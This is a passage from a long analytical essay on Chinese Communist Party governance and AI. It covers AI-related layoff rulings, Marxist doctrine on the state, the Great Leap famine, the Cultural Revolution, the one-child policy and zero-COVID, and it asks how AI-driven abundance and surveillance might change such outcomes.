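In July the *China Youth Daily* (2026) reported a similar judgment from Guangzhou. A company had abolished the job of a graphic designer, Mr Wei, after buying an AI drawing system. It had kept posts for designers who handled whole projects, but never offered him one or trained him for it. The arbitrators sided with the company, but two courts then ruled for Wei. The appeal judge said firms that profit from AI should take responsibility for resettling their workers.

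In practice, the Hangzhou ruling is closer to a higher price for dismissal than to a ban, although Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, makes it sound like a ban. Wei's employer had already paid him about 41,000 yuan, and the courts added about 35,000 yuan (roughly $5,000). A firm that expects an AI system to do a designer's work for years might well pay that. The rulings therefore slow automation less than they appear to. They also do nothing for graduates whom no firm hires. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, found that Chinese employees were still worried as top leaders pushed AI in a sluggish economy.

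The courts' reasoning would also weaken as AI improved. According to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, one judge in the Hangzhou case, Shi Guoqiang, did not think AI could yet substantially replace human workers. Wei won partly because his employer still needed designers. If AI could do every job in the firm, a judge could not cite another post for the worker, and the state would have to decide whether to support people who had no employer.

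### The state that was supposed to wither away

Marx expected the cost of administration to shrink as communist society developed. His collaborator Friedrich Engels, and later Lenin, thought the state existed so that one class could hold down another, and would wither away once there were no classes. In 1949, months before taking power, Mao wrote that political parties, including his own, would also disappear, and that communists were working to bring this about.

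The Party no longer talks like that. In its constitution, it calls its own leadership the most essential attribute of Chinese socialism and hopes to "forever stand at the forefront of the times". The Indian think tank CCAS compared the 2017 and 2022 versions and found that the later one added a phrase making the Party the highest force for political leadership.

A Party theorist could reply that there is no contradiction, because the Party must lead throughout the primary stage and the state will wither under communism, which is centuries off. This reply depends on communism being far away, so AI would weaken it. Stalin faced the same difficulty in 1939 and said the state would survive even under communism for as long as capitalist countries surrounded it. The Party could still use this excuse if China were merely the strongest of several powers, but not if the Party ruled the whole world,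 since no capitalist countries would remain.

The Party has another justification, because its constitution attributes continuing class struggle to conditions inside China as well as to foreign influence. It predicts that the struggle will last a long time and may sometimes intensify. It also instructs officials to distinguish "contradictions among the people" from contradictions with enemies, an idea Mao made central in a 1957 speech. Officials are supposed to listen to a villager who is angry about her pension, but they treat someone who wants the Party to give up power as an enemy. The Party decides who counts as an enemy, and it can change its mind quickly. Within a year or so of Mao's speech, it had labelled more than half a million people "rightists", many of them for criticism it had asked for.

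Abundance would settle the villager's complaint, but people would still argue about power, religion, identity and right and wrong. Those are the arguments the Party is most inclined to regard as hostile. Marxists usually explain discontent by material conditions, so they have trouble explaining a protester who has everything he needs. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who was promising communism within a couple of decades, said that anyone who called for opposition to it was clearly not in a normal mental state. Soviet psychiatrists later confined many dissidents to hospitals.

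In a 2013 speech, Xi put much of the blame for the Soviet collapse on officials who had repudiated Lenin and Stalin and so confused the party and the army about what they believed. If he is right, China would have just as much reason to police ideas once it was rich.

A reformer could also draw on this body of theory, because Marx wanted each person to develop freely and fully, and Chinese theorists still quote him on this. Lan Yang, in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, says we should judge a technology partly by whether it gives people more freedom of choice. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, thinks the growth of the private economy has expanded personal freedoms immensely, but adds that the authorities have consistently refused to let people organise independently. More wealth might well bring more of these personal freedoms, but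 neither the doctrine nor the record gives much reason to expect an opposition party.

### Whether Xi means it

Some of this matters more if Xi believes the doctrine. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who speaks Chinese and has met Xi many times, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that he does. Rudd calls Xi's outlook "Marxist nationalism" and thinks it has moved politics and the economy to the left and foreign policy towards nationalism. He also thinks changes in official ideology tend to come before changes in policy, which suggests that leaders don't invent the ideology afterwards to justify the policy. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) draws a similar conclusion from the 2013 speech, in which Xi described threats to his system more in ideological terms than in military or economic ones. He was addressing senior officials, and the Party's journal Qiushi published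 the text only in 2019, so he probably wasn't just performing for the public.

But a leader who cared only about discipline would also tell his officials to believe. A professor who had known Xi since their youth told American diplomats in 2009 that ambition and self-protection drove him, not ideology, according to a cable that WikiLeaks later published. Xi's economic policy also gives sceptics some support. Good Authority's *Xi Jinping wants common prosperity in China* found little anti-capitalism in the 2021 speech, in which Xi praised entrepreneurs and offered small firms lower taxes. His government halted the stock-market launch of Jack Ma's finance company in 2020, after Ma criticised regulators, but in February 2025, with growth weak, Xi invited Ma and other businessmen to a meeting and encouraged them to invest.

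Xi's commitment to Party rule and ideological discipline seems real on either view. It is much less clear that he wants the classless society that these are supposed to bring about. He seldom describes it and has done little to prepare for distribution according to need.

The two views suggest different policies on basic income. A leader who used doctrine only to stay in power would introduce one as soon as it looked like the cheapest way to keep people quiet. A leader who sincerely believed that struggle and hard work make good people might refuse, or insist on some service in return, even if robots could provide for everyone. Xi's warning against welfarism in a richer future fits the sincere believer better. However, he gave it when China still needed its workers, and warning against idleness also suited a government that wanted people to work.

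## The Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution

The Great Leap Forward of 1958, the Party's attempt to reach communism within a few years, led to the deadliest famine in history. Mao and his colleagues didn't know at first what was happening in the villages, but by early 1959 they knew enough to start correcting their mistakes. They stopped making corrections that summer, after Mao turned on a minister who had written to him about the mistakes. People who expect superintelligence to prevent anything similar tend to assume that the leaders didn't know about the problems.

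### From the commune to the empty depot

In the second half of 1958 the Party merged China's collective farms into about 26,000 people's communes of several thousand households each. The communes took over land, animals and often cooking pots, and fed everybody in communal kitchens. The government also banned people from storing or trading grain privately and stopped peasants from moving away, as Meng, Qian and Yared explain in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015). If a commune's depot ran out, its members had nowhere else to get food.

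Mao also wanted to double steel output in a year, so tens of millions of peasants left the fields to smelt scrap in backyard furnaces. The Leap is the classic case of campaign-style rule, in which leaders mobilise the masses to meet one overriding target. Officials who beat the target hoped for promotion, and the purge of "rightists" a year earlier had shown them what happened to people who raised doubts, so they competed to announce ever larger harvests. In September 1958 the *People's Daily* reported that a plot in Guangxi had yielded about 65 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare, more than a hundred times what a good field could produce. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for the year, and later cut the figure to 200 million.

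State buyers collected grain after the autumn harvest to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for foreign machinery. To see what a false report could do, suppose a commune of 10,000 people harvests 2,550 tonnes, its secretary reports 6,000, and the state takes 30 per cent of the reported figure. If he had told the truth, the state would have taken 765 tonnes and left nearly 180 kg for each person, or about 1,750 calories a day. Instead it takes 1,800 tonnes and leaves 75 kg each, or about 740 calories a day, before anyone sets aside seed for next year. State buyers think they have taken 30 per cent of the harvest when they have taken about 70 per cent, and the secretary can't ask for any of it back without admitting that he lied.

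By the end of 1958 the leaders knew that many of the figures were false. Mao spent several months reining in the communes, and in April 1959 he wrote to production teams urging them to report honest yields. In July, at a leadership meeting in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter criticising the Leap's exaggerations and waste. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading an anti-Party group and dismissed him. The Party punished more than three million people in the campaign against "right opportunism" that followed, and county officials who admitted to a shortage now risked being associated with Peng's views.

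Grain output per head fell by 15 per cent in 1959, but the state took a larger share of the harvest than it had the year before. When villagers couldn't deliver the grain, officials often assumed they were hiding it, and searched and beat them. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people died, officials sent militia to block the roads and told the post office to hold back letters about the hunger. Village food stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

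The government did not respond systematically until the summer. It then let families cook at home again and plant strips of sweet potatoes, and it sometimes ignored the black market. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the villages and began importing more than it exported, which ended the famine.

### Hunger where the harvests were best

The countryside had enough food. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages kept enough grain to give each person an average of about 2,300 calories a day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive, and 1,870 to do heavy work and raise healthy children. Their figures come from official statistics, which the government corrected after Mao's death. But the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the national harvest to push the average below 800 calories, and the recorded share was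 less than 30 per cent. Some villages must therefore have had far less than others.

To find out which, the three economists compared death rates with grain output in 19 provinces. Since officials had falsified harvest figures, they estimated output from weather, land and the size of the rural population. Provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years. The economists checked this in 511 counties using the number of people born in each year who were still alive at the 1990 census, which officials had no reason to falsify. Again, the famine had reduced these numbers most where farming conditions were best.

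They argue this happened because planners set quotas in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive districts. In a hypothetical case, two counties have 10,000 people each, and planners mean to leave everyone 200 kg of grain. They expect 2,500 tonnes from the poor county and 4,000 from the rich one, so they set quotas of 500 and 2,000 tonnes. Both harvests then fall 30 per cent short. The poor county harvests 1,750 tonnes, delivers 500 and keeps 125 kg per person. The rich county harvests 2,800 tonnes, delivers 2,000 and keeps only 80 kg per person, so its people starve.

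Nobody in this example lied. Meng and colleagues estimate that such quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. The estimate is rough, and false reports and political zeal could explain many of the other deaths. But it suggests that honest reporting would not have been enough unless somebody was also free to lower the quota after a bad harvest.

Provincial leaders had career reasons to over-collect grain. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with those led by alternates, who ranked lower and had more to gain from pleasing Mao. It reported that the alternates' provinces over-collected by about 3 per cent more, which was associated with roughly 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people, and that differences in rank explained nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

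These numbers are no longer reliable enough to use. The American Political Science Review, which published the study, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the study may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already used a better test. It compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have differed in little except status, and still found a gap in how much grain they took. Ambition plausibly made officials harsher, but nobody knows how many deaths it caused.

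### How many people died

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million (demographer Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (historian Frank Dikötter, 2010). Demographer Judith Banister estimated 30 million, and the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated about 35 million in *Tombstone* (2008). James C. Scott, reviewing *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books, wrote that Dikötter's figure is ten million higher than most experts' estimates but not preposterous.

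Demographers have to estimate the deaths that local officials failed to record, then subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway. China had about 650 million people, so if the normal death rate was 15 per thousand a year instead of 10, the famine killed nearly 10 million fewer people over three years. Dikötter and Yang Jisheng instead worked from Party archives, which Chinese scholars had been exploring for about a decade, according to *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of Dikötter's book. The archives also show that some victims died from violence rather than hunger. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes officials beating to death people they suspected of hoarding grain or who tried to escape to the cities.

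A few writers think the death toll was far lower. Yang Songlin, in *Telling the Truth*, blames much of the apparent toll on faults in the household registers and thinks researchers can verify far fewer than 30 million deaths. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?* rejects the death rates because Deng Xiaoping's government released them, and Deng had reason to discredit Mao. These are fair reasons to distrust an exact total, but the 1990 census doesn't depend on the old registers of deaths. It shows too few survivors among people born during the famine, partly because hungry women had fewer babies. It also shows too few among people born between 1954 and 1958, which a fall in births during the famine can't explain because those children were already alive.

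### Who did the killing after 1966

In January 1962 Mao and his colleagues discussed the disaster with 7,000 officials, and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, said that much of it was man-made. Mao admitted some fault but kept blaming bad implementation and "rightists", according to Wikipedia's *Great Leap Forward*. In 1966 he called on students and workers to attack enemies who had supposedly infiltrated the Party. The most senior targets of this Cultural Revolution were Liu and Deng Xiaoping, who had helped run the recovery. Liu died in custody in 1969. Red Guards beat Peng Dehuai, who died under guard in 1974.

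In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), the sociologist Andrew Walder used official histories of 2,213 counties and cities to tie 176,226 deaths to particular events. Local authorities and the army caused 130,378 of them, almost three-quarters. Rebels caused 37,046, mostly by fighting one another. Teenage Red Guards did torment their teachers, as in the usual picture of these years, but this accounts for few of the dead.

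The timing supports this. Rebels toppled almost half of China's local governments in January 1967 and more than three-quarters by the end of March, and rival factions fought for control that summer. The killing peaked in 1968, after the army had begun to restore order. New local authorities launched a hunt for hidden enemies, called "Cleansing the Class Ranks", in which people were executed, died under interrogation or killed themselves. Walder counted 96,109 deaths from this campaign, more than half of all the deaths he could tie to an event. Local historians had little reason to exaggerate the campaign's death toll, because in the official account the rebels caused the chaos.

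The true toll was several times larger, since many local histories mention killings without giving a number. Walder and Su (2003), in *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, used 1,520 county histories to estimate that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural areas and a similar number were permanently injured. Walder later estimated 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths nationwide, with another 22 to 30 million people beaten, imprisoned, banished or otherwise persecuted. His upper figure comes from 17 places where he also had internal records, which showed about 2.1 deaths per thousand people. According to Stanford University (2019), he had settled on 1.6 million by 2019. He also stressed, in the same account, that many of the rebels were officials who seized power from their superiors.

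The Cultural Revolution killed roughly two in every thousand people in China, at most half the share of the Soviet population killed in Stalin's terror of 1937–38. Most of those who suffered in China survived, but 3 or 4 per cent of the population were direct targets at some point, and many more saw a parent or colleague targeted.

### Good years and rare disasters

By the end of 1957, the grain harvest had grown almost without a break during the Party's eight years in power. Little in that record suggested that the worst famine in history was about to begin.

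This is why some people worry less about how the Party usually governs than about the small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Thirty million deaths average almost 400,000 a year over the 77 years since 1949, though nearly all of those years had no famine. A government with a single doctrine and no opposition can make the same mistake in every province at once. People who notice the mistake keep quiet, and nobody can point to a province that refused and did better. The damage can also last for decades. Dozens of dams in Henan, built during the Leap, collapsed in a typhoon in 1975, killing between tens of thousands and 240,000 people.

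Some wider evidence supports this. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, chiefly in China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. But China's famine accounts for much of that share, and three countries are a small sample. All three also combined dictatorship with a ban on private trade in food, so it is hard to say which did more harm.

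The best reply is that averages matter too. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that with China's death rate, India would have had 3.9 million fewer deaths a year in the mid-1980s. India, with its elections and free press, had avoided famine since independence. But every eight years, these extra deaths from ordinary poverty and disease added up to about as many as China had lost in the Leap, so someone choosing where to be born might reasonably have picked China.

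Abundance would weaken this defence of the Party. If machines made food and medicine almost free, far fewer people would die of poverty under any government, so rare disasters would account for more of the difference between good and bad governments.

### Whether it was only Mao

The Party gave its own answer in the Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981). The leadership admitted that the Party had launched the Great Leap "without careful investigation and study and without prior experimentation". It called the verdict on Peng "entirely wrong" and said that the campaign against him had cut short efforts to correct the Leap's mistakes. It also condemned the Cultural Revolution outright and held Mao chiefly responsible, a judgment more damaging than all but a few ruling parties have made of their founder while still in power.

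On this view, Mao was responsible for the disasters, and the Party learned from them. The state took almost 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 but about 10 per cent by 1965, and China has had no famine since. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, his successors had begun to break up the communes and had rehabilitated most of the people he had purged.

Yet Mao was still in charge when the state cut its grain quotas. He had evidently learned something about grain, but in 1966 he set out to destroy the colleagues who had repaired the damage. Stalin and Kim Jong Il also presided over enormous famines, so it is hard to attribute everything to Mao's character. The other Chinese leaders also did not stop him. Deng, who supervised the drafting of the resolution, pointed out in his *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (1981) that Mao had got carried away over the Great Leap but that the other leaders,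 including Deng himself, had gone along with it.

The resolution is also milder than it looks. The Central Committee blamed the famine partly on natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts, gave no death toll, and wrote only of "serious losses to our country and people". It still considered the 1957 attack on "rightists" correct and necessary, though far too broad. So the Party admitted it had been wrong to punish a loyal marshal for an honest letter, but it never gave up the right to punish people who questioned its rule. In his January 2013 speech, Xi told officials not to use the reform era to dismiss the Mao era, or the reverse.

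The more practical lesson was that no leader should again have Mao's power, and the Party has retreated from it. In March 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Deng had introduced the limit in 1982 to prevent another lifelong dictatorship, as Fox News' *China lawmakers abolish presidential term limits* reports. Hong Kong Free Press' *China officially scraps presidential term limits* (2018) reported an unusual burst of online criticism, which censors rushed to remove.

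The leader's two more powerful posts had never had formal term limits, so defenders of abolishing the presidential limit called it mere tidying up. But the Congressional Research Service's *China's Communist Party Absorbs More of the State* (2018) points out that general secretaries had observed an unwritten two-term limit since 2002. Xi later broke that limit by taking a third term as general secretary. In NPR's *Why Abolishing China's Presidential Term Limits Is Such a Big Deal* (2018), a Chinese scholar named Wu argued that the Party should instead have written term limits for the general secretary into its own charter.

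Xi still differs from Mao. Mao's Party purged Xi's father in 1962, and Xi spent seven years of his youth in a poor village in Shaanxi. He prizes order and seems most unlikely to invite students to storm Party offices. But this is limited reassurance, since most of the Cultural Revolution's victims died while the authorities were restoring order. Zhang, a scholar at the Central Party School, told NPR that the limits might one day return. They might, but Xi removed them so easily that they evidently could do little to restrain him.

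### What better machines would have changed

AI could solve the problem of false reports fairly easily. Satellites already estimate harvests well, and a model could compare the secretary's claim of 6,000 tonnes with pictures of his fields. It could also recalculate every county's quota within days of the harvest, which might have prevented many of the deaths that Meng and her colleagues attribute to fixed quotas. A competent model could have warned Mao in 1958 that planting seedlings closer together would not multiply yields.

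It is much less clear that Mao would have listened after Lushan. Peng had already told him by letter what was going wrong. The state also had grain, and eventually ran down about 30 million tonnes of reserves, enough to feed more than 350 million people for a year on the survival ration of 800 calories a day. Leaders could have opened the granaries in the winter of 1959 if they had wanted to save the villages.

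Unlike Peng's colleagues, an AI adviser would have no career or family to protect, but the people who built it would. If Mao had denounced a model for repeating Peng's criticisms, its engineers would have faced the same pressure as the provincial secretaries, and they could have retrained it within days.

Better machines might even have made the famine worse. Many peasants survived by illegally eating unripe crops from the fields, hiding grain or buying it on the black market, and some local officials let them. Cameras and drones covering every field and footpath would have caught them, and a machine ordered to protect the harvest might not have made the exceptions those officials did.

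Famine is unlikely in a world where robots grow the food. The Cultural Revolution is a more worrying precedent, because shortage didn't cause it. The economy had been recovering since 1962. Mao believed that enemies of socialism had taken over much of the Party, and better harvest data could not have changed his mind. A system that read every official's messages would probably have given him more suspects. His colleagues could not end the Cultural Revolution while he was alive, but they arrested his closest allies within a month of his death.

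## The one-child policy and zero-COVID

Mao's successors wanted to govern by evidence, and they promoted engineers. Dan Wang (2025) points out in *Empire of Engineers* that by 2002 all nine members of the Standing Committee had trained as engineers. They avoided famine, but the Party repeated some of Mao's mistakes in two enormous campaigns, the one-child policy and zero-COVID, each built around one number set at the top. Educated, methodical people ran both, so Mao's character and his contempt for experts probably don't fully explain the disasters of his time.

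### Steering a population

The one-child policy began in 1980 and owed much to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has talked to many insiders, explains in *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) that Mao had nearly wiped out sociology and demography, while most defence scientists kept working. So when the new leaders wanted a scientific population policy, Song had computers and powerful friends, and few people in China were qualified to check his work.

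A population projection starts with the number of people of each age, applies birth and death rates, ages everyone by a year and repeats. Each generation is nearly 50% larger than the last if women have three children each, and about half as large if they have one. Song and a colleague projected that at three children per woman China would pass 3 billion people by 2050, according to *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017). Song's group also chose an ideal population for 2080, 700 million or less, and calculated the birth rate needed to reach it, much as an engineer calculates how to steer a missile. That rate was closer to one child per woman than to two.

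Song's arithmetic may have been fine, but his data were poor. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time. Song had also borrowed from the Club of Rome, a Western group that predicted in 1972 that growth would soon exhaust the planet, and Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes him as modifying its work boldly and arbitrarily. People are also harder to control than missiles. A farmer who expects a son to support him in old age, for example, may hide his wife's pregnancy. Song prevailed over a critic named Liang Zhongtang, who argued at key meetings that many rural families found having only one child unthinkable.

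Song's frightening projection was already out of date. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, show that births per woman had fallen from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. The main cause was an earlier campaign for later marriages, longer gaps between births and fewer children, which began under Mao and was already coercive. Liang wanted to continue this approach with a two-child limit. Greenhalgh and a colleague calculated in 1985 that his plan could keep the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. Under the stricter one-child policy, the population exceeded that target by more than 60 million.

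Better forecasts might not have changed the decision. According to Greenhalgh, the leaders foresaw that they might run short of workers, soldiers and people to look after the old, but they thought economic growth mattered more.

### Quotas and operations

In 1983 Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and fitted 17.8 million contraceptive coils. About 21 million babies were born that year. Brookings' *The end of China's one-child policy* says that a large proportion of these operations were involuntary.

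Villagers resisted so much that from 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. It then tightened enforcement through the "one-veto rule", under which a local Party secretary who missed his birth target could lose his promotion or his post however well the local economy was doing. In April 1991 the new Party secretary of Guan county, in Shandong, noticed that the county ranked last in the province for birth control. Later accounts describe a campaign from 1 May to 10 August in which officials forced abortions even on women expecting a first child, which the national policy allowed.

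The one-child policy continued Mao's campaign-style rule after his death. The birth-control bureaucracy had half a million employees and 85 million part-timers, some of whom recorded women's menstrual cycles, according to Xin En Lee. The bureaucracy was still forcing abortions three decades after the policy began. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi demanded 40,000 yuan from Feng Jianmei, who was seven months pregnant with her second child. When her family couldn't pay, the officials held her down and injected her with a drug that killed the fetus. Her relatives put photographs online, and the outcry led to an investigation.

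### How many births it prevented

The government has claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure comes from a study the government commissioned in the 1990s, which fitted a straight line to China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and actual births. The study's estimate was 338 million for all birth planning since 1970. Officials later raised this to 400 million and sometimes credited it all to the one-child policy.

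Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". They looked at 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 resembled China's. By 1998 these countries averaged 22 births per thousand people, while the straight-line projection for China was 28. China's economy also grew much faster than theirs, which should have lowered its birth rate further.

Goodkind then used the same 16 countries in a full population projection and found that China would have had 520 million more people by 2015 if its fertility had followed theirs. He attributed 400 million of them to the one-child programme. With Vietnam as the comparison, the total for all birth planning fell to 360 million. He also argued that China's very low fertility arrived two or three decades earlier than its income would predict. Wang and Cai (2018) replied that this was "spreadsheet demography" that puts population before people. Critics of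 the official figure have suggested roughly 100 million for the one-child policy itself.

The policy's effect on births can't be tested directly, and estimates depend heavily on how far one thinks fast economic growth alone would have reduced them. The response to looser rules supports the critics. In 2013 the government allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child. By August 2015 only 15 per cent of the 11 million or so eligible couples had applied. Births rose briefly after the policy ended, then fell from nearly 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023. But Goodkind thinks the policy itself led parents to want small families, and if so, low demand for second children doesn't show that the policy had little effect.

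### Why it lasted until 2015

Both sides can agree that China stopped needing the one-child policy long before it ended. By the early 1990s, fertility had fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. Officials could also learn from an experiment in Yicheng county, Shanxi, which had run Liang's two-child scheme since the mid-1980s. Between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, the county's population grew more slowly than the country's. Leading Chinese demographers appealed for change in 2004, 2009 and 2015.

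Some of those demographers say in the Brookings article that the policy ended at least a decade late, because leaders had made population control part of their claim to rule and the bureaucracy had become entrenched. Greenhalgh says leaders realised within years that they had made a terrible mistake, but couldn't admit it to the public. The harms of the delay included perhaps 20 to 40 million more men than women, since many parents allowed only one child made sure it was a boy.

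The leaders finally relented after the working-age population began to shrink in 2012. They now want more babies, although officials in Xinjiang cut Uyghur births more aggressively soon after the policy change than before it. Hardly anyone has been held accountable for the old policy. Peng Peiyun, who long oversaw its enforcement, died in December 2025 at 96. Yi (2026) complains in *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* that some obituaries praised her as a reformer.

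### The colour of a code

The zero-COVID campaign began well for most people, but not in Wuhan, where police had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues about the virus. Deaths in three Wuhan districts were 56 per cent above the expected level in the first three months of 2020, according to *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025). The government closed the city on 23 January, and after that first outbreak the country was largely free of the disease for about two years. China reported 4,820 COVID deaths for 2020 and 2021. Li cites an estimate of 17,900 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), which is still tiny for a population of 1.4 billion.

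Health codes helped make this possible. A phone app combined a person's test results, travel and contacts into a colour, and people scanned a code at the door of a shop or station to show their colour. Green let them in, yellow usually meant isolation or more tests, and red meant quarantine. Officially, only infected people and their close contacts got a red code, according to Sixth Tone.

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. Depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Several told Luo (2022) that their health codes had been green at home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station. According to SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, two city officials, one of them a deputy head of the Party committee that supervises the police and courts, decided to turn depositors' codes red, and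 three others carried this out, changing 1,317 depositors' codes. The state-run Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* adds that they simply asked a data company to make the change.

The depositors complained publicly, and the city's anti-corruption authority punished all five officials. The punishments didn't stop the security forces from suppressing the protest by other means, even if they show that the Party recognised an abuse and stopped it. On 10 July hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and unidentified men in white shirts beat them. The next day regulators announced that they would begin repaying people with small deposits, a concession the depositors could not have won from quarantine.

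### Shanghai and the sudden exit

Omicron, a far more infectious variant, made the zero-COVID strategy much harder. In March 2022 senior medical experts gave the cabinet a detailed plan for reopening. They went quiet after an outbreak in Shanghai led Xi to lock the city down, according to *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023), an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. For about two months most of Shanghai's 25 million people could not leave their homes or compounds freely, and many struggled to get food. Not all of China was like this, as Adam Tooze points out in *Whither China?*. In June, cities with 40 per cent of the country's GDP had no lockdown measures.

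Xi told the Standing Committee in May to struggle against anyone who doubted the policy. Minxin Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, thinks this made even sensible preparations dangerous. A mayor who stocked up on fever medicine or pushed harder to vaccinate the elderly might seem to expect Xi's policy to fail, and nobody wanted to give that impression before the Party congress in October, where Xi was to take his third term. Like the county secretaries after Lushan, officials kept carrying out a policy that many knew was failing.

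On 10 November, after the congress, Xi approved a modest loosening. Two weeks later a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them. Crowds gathered in several cities that weekend, some holding up blank sheets of paper, and a few people in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. Police dispersed the crowds and later detained some of the protesters. On 7 December the government dropped nearly all its controls, at the start of winter, when many old people were unvaccinated. A former disease-control official told the Associated Press that even three days' notice would have been good.

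Beijing says the protests didn't cause the change. The Spectator reports that state media trace it to the November meeting. That is partly true, but on 22 November the government was still promising to keep zero-COVID. Pei thinks the main causes were the cost and the growing evidence that the controls didn't work against Omicron. The economy had barely grown in the second quarter, and local governments were running out of money for tests. He thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. State employees who spoke to the Associated Press gave the protests more weight, and one called them "the trigger".

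### The deaths that followed

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* that 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died in December 2022 and January 2023 than normally would have. Since China had published no suitable death records, they counted the obituaries that two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin publish for all current and retired staff. They then measured how much Baidu searches for words such as "crematorium" had risen in those two regions, and assumed that the ratio between the rise in deaths and the rise in searches was the same everywhere. If, say, Beijing's searches rose by 200 per cent and its deaths by 240 per cent, a 100 per cent rise in another province's searches would imply a 120 per cent rise in deaths there.

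The estimate is based on 203 obituaries from those two months, and its uncertainty range is 0.71 to 4.43 million. University staff are older than the general public, which could make the estimate too high, but also better off, which could make it too low. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, found three other national estimates, all lower, and judged all four to have a high risk of bias. Death registers from one Shanghai district, which are firmer evidence, recorded 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal. The official national figure of roughly 81,000 hospital deaths is plainly far below the total.

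Defenders of the policy can accept nearly all of this. Even 1.87 million deaths is 1.3 per thousand people, while the United States lost more than 3 per thousand to COVID. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic using online mourning* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023), which also used Baidu searches, estimated that 1.48 million fewer people than normal died during the zero-COVID years and about 713,000 more after the exit, a net saving of about 767,000 lives. Lockdowns may have changed how people mourned and what they searched for, so this estimate is as rough as the others. Still, the Party very probably saved a great many lives by keeping the virus out until people had some vaccine protection.

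University of Hong Kong modelling suggests that better vaccination and more antiviral drugs would have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 of the deaths after reopening. The government had a year to prepare after Omicron emerged, but it never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for the general public.

### Whether it would have turned back

The two campaigns suggest that the danger shrank after Mao but did not end. His successors killed far fewer people, and Xi took months to abandon zero-COVID, whereas the one-child policy lasted 35 years. Pei sees this as a sign that the Party has a pragmatic side. Dan Wang is less impressed, and says that when engineers find something isn't working, they "switch with no loss of speed" in another direction.

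The policies also failed in different ways. Zero-COVID missed its own target because infections rose whatever officials did. The one-child policy could meet its targets year after year while doing enormous harm, so leaders who watched those numbers had little reason to stop. AI would let a government meet many more of its targets. Villagers won their exemption in 1984 because local officials couldn't make them obey. An AI system that read every clinic's records and every woman's phone would have found the hidden pregnancies without 85 million part-time workers.

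Abundance would remove some of the motives for such policies. A country with plenty of food and energy would not need to limit births to save them, and AI that designed better vaccines could make lockdowns unnecessary. But the Party already had access to better vaccines in 2022 and turned them down. Better forecasts would help only if someone like Liang could run a rival model and show it to leaders who hadn't made up their minds. Song's projections persuaded people partly because so few could test them, and that problem would be worse with an AI that only the leadership was allowed to question.

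The Party's need for workers seems to have mattered more than its fear of protest. It relaxed the one-child policy when the workforce was shrinking, even though there had been no mass protests. If Pei is right about 2022, the Party would have ended zero-COVID even without fearing protest, though perhaps some months later and with more medicine in pharmacies. If its factories and tax revenues hadn't depended on people leaving their homes, it would have had only one of its two main reasons to end the policy, which was Omicron.

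## Xinjiang

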